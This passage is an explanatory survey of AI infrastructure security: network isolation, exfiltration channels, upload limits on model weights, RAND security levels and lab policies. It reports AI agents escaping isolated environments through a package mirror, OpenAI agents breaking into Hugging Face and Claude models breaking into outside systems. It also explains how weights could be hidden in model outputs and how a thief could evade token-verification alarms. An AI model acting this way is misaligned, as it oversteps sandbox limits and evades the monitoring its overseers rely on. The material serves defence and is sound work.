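Processes on a single machine can have a similar weakness. Triton, NVIDIA's general-purpose model server, runs Python models in a separate process and exchanges data with it through a private area of shared memory. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how an attacker without a login could take over the server. An error message revealed the area's name. Triton also let users name a shared memory area for their own data without checking whether it was private, so the attacker could name this one and corrupt the messages in it.

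SecurityWeek reports that two of the three flaws in this chain were high severity and one was medium. The first flaw only leaked a name, so an operator who ranked flaws by their individual effects might have postponed fixing it. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), the main flaw became public on 6 August 2025 and version 25.07 fixed it.

### A default-deny policy, in words

In Kubernetes, an administrator can block most pods from connecting to a vulnerable model server. For example, if the model servers run in a namespace called "models" and the AI gateway runs in one called "gateway", the administrator writes two network policies for "models".

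- The first applies to every pod in the namespace, in both directions, and permits no connections. On its own it cuts the pods off.
- The second applies to pods labelled "model-server". It lets them accept connections on port 8000 from pods labelled "ai-gateway" in the "gateway" namespace.

Permissions in Kubernetes network policies are additive, so the second policy allows one route that the first blocks. Responses return over the same connection and need no separate rule. If the gateway's namespace also blocks outgoing traffic, it needs a matching rule to let requests out.

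The second policy has to combine the label and the namespace in a single condition. If the administrator lists them as two separate conditions, a pod needs to meet only one, so every pod in the gateway's namespace can reach the model.

A model that runs across several pods needs another rule that lets those pods reach one another. An intruder could still use a flaw like ShadowMQ to move between them, but a notebook elsewhere in the cluster couldn't connect to them.

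These network policies work only if the cluster's network plug-in enforces them. Calico and Cilium do. Flannel, a simpler plug-in, ignores them unless the operator adds another component to enforce them, and Kubernetes shows no error. SemiAnalysis testers found a shared cluster where the policies did not work. The reliable test is to start a pod outside the gateway's namespace and confirm that it can't connect to the model endpoint.

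Even enforced network policies leave gaps. They generally don't cover InfiniBand traffic, which has to be isolated with partitions instead. Programs running on a node can usually still reach the pods on it, and anyone allowed to create pods in the gateway's namespace can give one the "ai-gateway" label and so get it past the policy.

### What a model server may contact

A running model server needs few outside connections, perhaps only to the storage that holds its weights and to a logging service, so its allow-list (the list of permitted destinations) can be short. Notebooks and training jobs need more outside connections.

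Firewalls usually filter by address, but a large cloud service has many changing addresses, shared by all its customers. A proxy can check the destination's name instead. Even then, a rule that allows a cloud's storage service also allows uploads to an attacker's bucket there, so the rule has to name the company's buckets. Anthropic lists a similar control, which prevents anyone from writing model weights to storage outside its perimeter.

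The malware on the LiteLLM gateway tried to send out stolen keys with a Python library, and then with the download programs curl and wget. Removing curl and wget from the container image would still have left the Python library, whereas a network block applies to all three. In the Kestra case, Microsoft saw the attackers save some of what they collected in the application's own data store. They might then have read it through the exposed interface. An allow-list for new outgoing connections wouldn't stop that, because the data would leave as an ordinary reply to an incoming request.

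#### Package mirrors

Jobs without internet access still need software, which they usually get from a mirror, an internal server that stores copies of public packages. Every isolated job can reach the mirror, and the mirror can often reach the internet. OpenAI's agents used a server of this kind to communicate and then to get out of their isolated environment.

The safest package mirror lets jobs read packages but not upload anything, and a separate process fills it from an approved list. If the mirror instead fetches whatever a job requests, it sends the requested name outside the network, and a job could hide data in that name. Holding back new releases for a day also helps. The malicious LiteLLM release was public for less than two hours, so a mirror with a one-day delay would never have delivered it. The delay also holds back security fixes, unless staff can approve urgent ones early.

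#### Name lookups

A machine that can't open outside connections can often still look up domain names. Its resolver (the service that turns names into addresses) forwards the query until it reaches a server that the domain's owner controls. A program can therefore send a secret to an attacker by including it in a lookup for a name under the attacker's domain, even if the firewall blocks every later connection.

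One DNS lookup can carry roughly 125 bytes, enough for a 256-bit key. A terabyte would take about eight billion lookups, or 93 days at 1,000 a second, a rate that would be conspicuous. Like the covert channels on shared GPUs, this leak is mainly a risk to credentials. Operators can fix it by having the resolver answer only for approved names. On AWS this requires a separate DNS firewall, because a machine's ordinary firewall rules don't apply to the cloud's own resolver.

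#### Requests the server is tricked into making

Many AI applications fetch images or documents from web addresses that users supply, so that the model can describe or summarise them. In server-side request forgery, an attacker supplies an internal address instead, and the server may fetch a page that the attacker couldn't reach directly. The most valuable target is often the metadata service, which provides the machine's cloud credentials.

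Microsoft found what looked like a test of this kind on a RAGFlow server, which sent a request to a service that security testers use to check whether requests arrive. Several days later, the attackers ran code on the same server. An alert for unexpected destinations could have given the owner those days to respond.

The application should resolve each hostname to its IP address, refuse internal addresses, and repeat the check after every redirect. Fetching pages from a separate machine with no credentials and no route to internal systems is safer. Newer versions of cloud metadata services also require a special header or session token, which a simple forged request can't supply.

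All these controls depend on correct settings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models had internet access because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. Before each evaluation, staff can check for such mistakes by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment.

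### Limiting bandwidth to protect weights

Because model weights are so large, a company can try to slow their theft even after an intruder has reached them. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) proposed capping the total data that leaves the inference servers. In the extreme case, even an attacker who fully controlled the servers couldn't get the weights out, while customers still received answers.

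Copying a terabyte out of a network takes 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second and 9.3 days at ten megabits per second. Few security teams would reliably stop the faster theft, especially at night, but a team would have a reasonable chance of stopping the slower one.

Anthropic announced limits of this kind on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* calls them "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" and counts them among more than 100 security measures. They limit the rate of outgoing traffic from the environments that hold weights, and security systems can block traffic if unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The company expected the limits eventually to be low enough to make it very hard to steal the weights before being detected. It also said that setting the limits had forced it to learn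 how data left its systems.

In a longer account, Anthropic called the control experimental and a step towards keeping weights on air-gapped networks, which aren't connected to outside networks. Neither document gives the limit, so outsiders can't calculate how long it would take to steal Anthropic's weights.

Anthropic's bandwidth limits were still in place in 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's commentary, notes that the company listed them among ten controls on weights and removed its caveats about six of the ten from the public version. Readers can't tell whether the bandwidth limits were among the six.

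According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By 19 October, it had built prototypes and planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototypes mainly tested how much isolation would slow staff down, and did not focus on matching physical security.

### Can a thief get around the limit?

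#### Many exits

An attacker can split stolen model weights across many connections. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) gives the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak a different ten-thousandth of the model. If the model is one terabyte, each server sends 100 megabytes, which takes 80 seconds at ten megabits per second. A limit on each server's outbound traffic is therefore almost useless against an attacker who controls the whole fleet, so the limit has to apply to the data centre's total outbound traffic.

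The control also has to apply everywhere the model runs. In February 2026, Anthropic's main models ran on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as on its own service. Because the copies are identical, a thief could combine pieces of the weights taken from different sites. The owner also needs a fast connection to send new weights to every site, and that connection must allow only approved transfers. Otherwise it would be the best route for stealing the weights.

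#### Compression

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) argues that a thief can compress a model's weights much further than a company that has to run them. The thief groups similar pieces of the model, sends a short code for each piece, and retrains the damaged copy afterwards.

| Outgoing limit | One terabyte | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
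|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 14 hours | 2.2 hours |

The evidence is good for the lower figure on a small model and weak for the higher one. A model with 1.5 billion parameters went from 56.5% to 54.9% on a knowledge test after what Brown and colleagues describe as 16-fold compression, which required retraining on a billion tokens. A model with seven billion parameters, retrained much less, fell from 70.5% to 61.2% at about sevenfold compression. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and didn't run full tests of its abilities. Still, a security team should assume that a determined thief will send much less than the full file.

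Making weights harder to compress gained only 3–10% in tests. Another defence regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. Undoing this for a single layer took little work, but rebuilding a whole model seemed much harder.

#### Busy services

An upload limit can't be lower than the volume of data that customers need. A reply defending the method under *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* says that a laboratory's normal output is probably similar in size to its best model's weights. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* roughly estimates Google's output in July 2025 at seven terabytes of text a day. If ten data centres shared that equally, each would need to send 700 gigabytes a day. A limit at that level would let a terabyte out in about a day and a half.

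If the company inspects outgoing traffic, the thief would still have to hide the weights in the model's answers. Brown and colleagues estimate how long this would take by dividing the model's compressed size by the amount of hidden data the thief can receive per day. That amount is the number of accounts the thief controls, multiplied by the data each account receives per day and the share of that data that can carry hidden information. The table uses their upper estimates of 200,000 accounts and a one-tenth share for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters.

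| What each account receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

Attackers can steal model weights much faster through image and speech outputs than through text because the files are much larger. A company can generate images and speech on separate machines so that the servers holding the main model's weights send out only text.

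Text is also easier to compress than weights, so a company can set a tighter limit on outgoing data without sending customers less text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) takes this further with a design in which the strongest model never writes to customers. A weaker model drafts the text and asks the strongest model short questions, and the answers are limited to a few bits.

#### Checking the answers

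A company can also check whether its model produced the text it is sending. Models choose each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that the company can record. A trusted second server repeats the calculation with the same seed and compares the tokens. If a compromised server has changed some tokens to hide data, those tokens won't match. GPUs round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so a few unaltered tokens won't match either, and an attacker can pass off altered tokens as rounding differences.

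Rinberg and colleagues report that checks of this kind cut the hidden data that a 30-billion-parameter model could leak by more than 99.5%, while falsely flagging less than 1% of honest tokens. With a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a terabyte of weights would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found that a simple alarm based on those checks eventually flagged nearly every stream of honest traffic. The paper's alternative adds up weak evidence across many responses and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. A thief who didn't know the seed triggered this alarm after a median of 6 to 14 responses, depending on the model. A thief who knew the seed could change only tokens that were nearly tied with another choice. On one model, the alarm missed this thief in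 every test of 250 responses, even at the highest rate tested, 0.03 bits per token. Keri Warr of Anthropic contributed to both studies.

Anthropic has built a prototype that runs a similar check on its production service. It also signs all its internal token traffic, and by October this had caught one rare, harmless fault.

#### Slow theft

An alarm that goes off at ten megabits per second won't catch a thief who sends data at five, which is fast enough to take a terabyte in 18.5 days. The company therefore also has to compare the total data that leaves with the amount its customers should have received. If this check limits the thief to a gigabyte a day, stealing the same terabyte takes almost three years, and the model may be worth little by then.

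Small secrets don't lose their value in the same way, and sending them takes far less bandwidth. At 0.03 bits per token, sending a terabyte would take about 260 trillion tokens, more than two months of Google's entire estimated output in July 2025. A 256-bit key would take about 8,400 tokens, or a few long answers.

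## Published security levels and requirements for AI infrastructure

Each defence described so far stops only some attackers, so a company has to decide which ones to plan for. Several public documents match defences to attackers. The most influential is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the non-profit research organisation RAND. Companies and governments have used its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, in much of what they have written since.

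### How RAND set its five levels

Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists. They built the levels in four steps.

1. They divided attackers into five classes by skill and resources.
2. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. They found real cases of most of them.
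3. Experts rated how feasible each attack was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against a technology company with only basic security.
4. The authors generally placed each defence in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it should stop.

For example, if criminal groups scored 1 for reading data from a computer's stray radio signals and intelligence agencies scored 3, shielding against this attack would belong in SL4. The experts judged eight of the 38 attacks to be infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two stronger classes.

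| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Isolation | Access | Hardware and premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Standard cloud and network products | Minimal permissions, multifactor login | Modern devices that block malicious code |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, with copies tracked | Hardware login keys and a log of every sensitive action | Guarded data centres |
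| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Dedicated devices for weights, two independent layers of defence | Approval by several people, and tools that make weights hard to copy | Vetted suppliers, searches for hidden devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated weight storage, output limits enforced by hardware | Special hardware at every external interface | Confidential computing where available, audited hardware code |

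SL5 is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. Each level includes the requirements of all lower levels, so a company that uses GPUs with confidential computing but has a shared administrator password doesn't meet SL1.

RAND considered only the theft of weights. A company could meet SL3 and still have its customers' conversations stolen or face a huge bill because someone stole a key. RAND also describes the lists as a starting point, not a standard for compliance. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers but much less about side channels, physical attacks and attacks by states, so the requirements for SL4 and SL5 rest on less certain judgements than those for the lower levels.

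### Work on the fifth level

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit project to work out what the highest level, SL5, requires. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it has more than 50 participants, including AI laboratories, chip suppliers and data centre operators. The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 controls and is meant to achieve SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The first version covers buildings, hardware and staff, which companies have to plan years ahead. The SL5 Task Force (2026) wants laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, without working under its restrictions until then.

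Current accelerators fall short of this level. *Security Architecture* names the two weaknesses behind TEE.fail: GPUs depend on the processor's protection, and vendors exclude physical attacks. Current chips also can't prevent an attacker from combining several permitted operations to extract data. The document suggests designs in which the accelerator controls its own protection and the customer doesn't have to trust the processor.

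RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposed an SL5 facility for running finished models. It would divide the system into strictly separate parts, connect them with data diodes (devices that pass data in one direction only) and check the design mathematically. RAND says companies can build it today with proven technology, although its 2024 report called security against the most capable states "currently not possible", a judgement that *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites. The new design has an easier task because a finished model can run on software that rarely changes.

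*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) makes a similar case for purpose-built facilities with fixed software and very few people on site, and sees "limited upside" in adding controls to a general-purpose data centre. Researchers who change their code every day could hardly work in such a facility, so the problem of securing training and research remains.

Isolating the weights doesn't protect the methods used to produce them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal these methods and proposes five separate security levels for protecting them. A spy may learn a valuable technique from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, which limits on network traffic can't prevent.

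### What the laboratories have promised

Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels most directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. The recommendations apply to the whole industry, and Google says its own adoption may depend on what other developers do.

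Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for all developers whose models could replace leading weapons experts or automate AI research. Anthropic commits to less for its own models. If a model could replace weapons experts, Anthropic will apply protections at least as strong as its current standard, ASL-3, to more kinds of misuse. If a model could automate AI research, Anthropic will complete ambitious security projects and closely monitor its development work.

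Anthropic's ASL-3 sounds like RAND's SL3 but covers fewer attackers. The attackers it excluded had at first included only those insiders who were highly sophisticated and working for a state. In May 2025, eight days before announcing that ASL-3 was in force, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger at that stage came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a trick that gets around a model's safeguards) was more likely to cause this than a theft. The argument is reasonable for misuse, but one insider could make stolen weights available to everyone. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

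OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, whose main structure was last revised in April 2025, uses its own levels, High and Critical. At the Critical level, it requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls named in public | Approval by several people, temporary access, decoy weights, limits on outgoing traffic | Approval by several people, private network links, limits on outgoing traffic | Mainly target levels |
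| Outside checks in the framework | Yearly review of procedures, and review of risk reports in some cases | Outside tests of safeguards when OpenAI thinks them warranted | No required test of the security level |
| Strengthened | Goals for data centre and platform security added in October 2026 | Stricter isolation of research since August 2026 | A target level for each dangerous capability since February 2025 |
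| Weakened or conditional | No general promise to pause since February 2026 | May relax requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Adoption may depend on other developers |

**Anthropic** has published the most detail. Under its 2024 plans, described on an Anthropic policy page, staff get only temporary access to model weights and need a hardware login key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval. The plans also include fake weights that alert the security team if an intruder touches them.

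Version 3 of the policy, in February 2026, dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now promises to delay only if it has a clear lead, or if all competitors with similarly capable models have strong protections but Anthropic doesn't. It argues that a pause by one careful company could let the least careful ones set the pace of AI development.

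The new policy relies on a public list of goals that Anthropic says are "not hard commitments". thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this leaves almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. The goals have had some effect, since Anthropic publicly reports missed and changed deadlines. For example, according to its *Previous goals*, Anthropic postponed part of its work on isolated networks from May to September 2026 to focus on broader security improvements.

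Anthropic's industry recommendations call for SL4 once models can automate AI research, which it thinks its own models could do as soon as early 2027. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of its planned security improvements by 1 July 2027, so the work may be unfinished when its models reach that point.

The policy requires only limited outside verification. The yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its security works. An outside review of a risk report is mandatory only when a model could automate AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can now also request one at any time. RAND's SL3 includes a more direct test, in which an elite outside team with access to the code tries to break in, including by acting as an insider.

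However, outside access is growing. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. The six-week delay shows that Anthropic may still hold back a model without a binding promise to do so, but the company's stated reasons were misuse and unauthorised actions by the model, not theft of its weights.

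**OpenAI** tightened its rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to SecurityWeek, research jobs that run untrusted or model-written code now need stronger sandboxes. OpenAI also paused one kind of training for two weeks for models it planned to release, and held back its largest planned training run. Abdullahi asks whether OpenAI will write these emergency measures into its next framework, in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Until then, OpenAI can withdraw them more easily than it could a published commitment.

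### OpenAI's six proposals, two years later

In May 2024, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* called for six additions to ordinary security. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* summarises OpenAI's reasoning that models have to be online to be useful, which exposes their weights to attack. Some of the proposals now exist as products, while others are still plans.

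| Proposal | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Weights that only approved accelerators can decrypt | Available with confidential GPUs and attestation, though an operator who can open the server may defeat it |
| Strong isolation of networks and tenants | Available, but the SemiAnalysis audit found serious failures. Anthropic has only prototypes of fully isolated environments |
| Better physical and operational security in data centres | Detailed designs from RAND and a first standard from the SL5 Task Force |
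| Audits and compliance rules made for AI | Mostly drafts |
| AI for cyber defence | In use |
| Resilience, redundancy and research | Continuing, with no clear point of completion |

AI for defence has probably advanced furthest. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that an OpenAI agent found 13 security problems on company president Greg Brockman's personal website in about 15 minutes. A personal website is much easier to check than a GPU cluster, but routine checks like this could find many of the exposed servers and forgotten keys that led to recent break-ins.

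OpenAI already used some of the other measures in 2024. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists network separation, access that expires and limits on outgoing traffic. Two years later, OpenAI's agents still reached the internet through a shared package server, so a list of controls isn't enough to tell whether they can be bypassed.

### Government guidance and law

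American guidance for AI infrastructure is mostly voluntary and unfinished. The standards agency NIST publishes a general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and is writing "overlays" that select and adapt controls for AI. For instance, the catalogue includes controls for restricting access to sensitive data, and an overlay could specify how to do this for model weights.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* got its current name in October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST plans overlays for five uses, including one for AI developers. So far it has published a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast). Neither document specifies the controls NIST expects a laboratory to apply to its model weights.

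*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a separate NIST draft, addresses the subject more directly. It starts from the security of supercomputers, which also connect thousands of processors for large jobs. The law-firm summary *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes the draft as an analysis of threats and gaps with basic recommendations. The draft follows from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for standards for high-security AI data centres.

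Existing standards don't fit AI data centers well. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* argues that ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the traffic in an AI cluster, and that operators will hesitate to shut down machines after an intrusion because idle computing time is expensive. At the 2026 rental price of $2.65 an hour per H100, stopping 100,000 of them for a day would cost about $6.4 million.

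In April 2024, the US National Security Agency and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, issued *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. This non-binding guidance advises organisations that run AI systems to harden the interfaces to model weights and aggressively isolate weight storage, for example in a highly restricted part of the network. In May 2025, several of the same agencies published guidance on AI data, also non-binding, which recommends encryption, digital signatures and records of where data came from.

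The European Union's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act lets the European Commission enforce this requirement from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories have to state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Its main measures for unreleased weights are as follows.

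- Keep a register of every device and place that stores them.
- Encrypt them, and limit which people and programs can reach them.
- Make the interfaces to them resistant to copying.
- Screen staff, and use sandboxes to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out.

These duties resemble RAND's SL3 more than SL4 or SL5. The code doesn't make a general exception for sophisticated insiders, so ASL-3 alone may not satisfy it. According to Anthropic's policy, the company uses separate documents to handle legal requirements that go further than the policy.

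California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but doesn't set a security level. Developers must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Anthropic (2026) proposes a federal law that would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as such an incident. That is a better rule, because the harm from stolen weights may come long after the theft or be impossible to trace to the weights.

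### How much security is enough?

Those who want SL5 soon expect both models and attackers to improve quickly. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach SL5 and warns that AI will also make less well-funded attackers more dangerous. RAND notes that a state's hackers can reuse their existing tools, so attacking one more company takes far fewer resources than developing the attack did.

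Opponents argue that SL5 security would slow research and address the wrong problem. Anthropic hasn't published how much its prototypes of isolated environments slowed its staff, so neither side can say how much SL5 would slow research.

Recent losses support the case for basic security measures. Zeabur's administrator tokens never expired, LiteLLM's developers failed to revoke a leaked key, and several GPU clouds ran software with flaws that the suppliers had fixed long before. Measures from SL1 and SL2 would have prevented or limited most of these losses. The two leaks of leading models that RAND mentions, from Meta and Mistral, apparently began with people who had legitimate access and did not require state hackers.

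This evidence is seriously biased because the public learns only about attacks that someone detected and disclosed. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most of the known cases also involved keys, computing time and customer data, so they provide little evidence about who might try to steal the weights of the most capable models.

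A company can't reach SL5 without the hygiene measures in the lower levels. The disagreement is about spending on facilities and hardware before anyone knows whether they will be necessary. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, based on input from 21 experts, proposes a standard that begins with current best practice and becomes stricter in phases. This phased approach suits most cloud providers and companies that use AI, whose immediate risk is a stolen key or an unpatched server.

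A laboratory building its own data centres can't wait as long, because adding shielding, one-way links or audited hardware to a finished building could take years. Shortening the lifetime of an access token takes only an afternoon. The case for paying for the shielding, links and hardware early is therefore much stronger than the case for making every researcher work under SL5 rules now.
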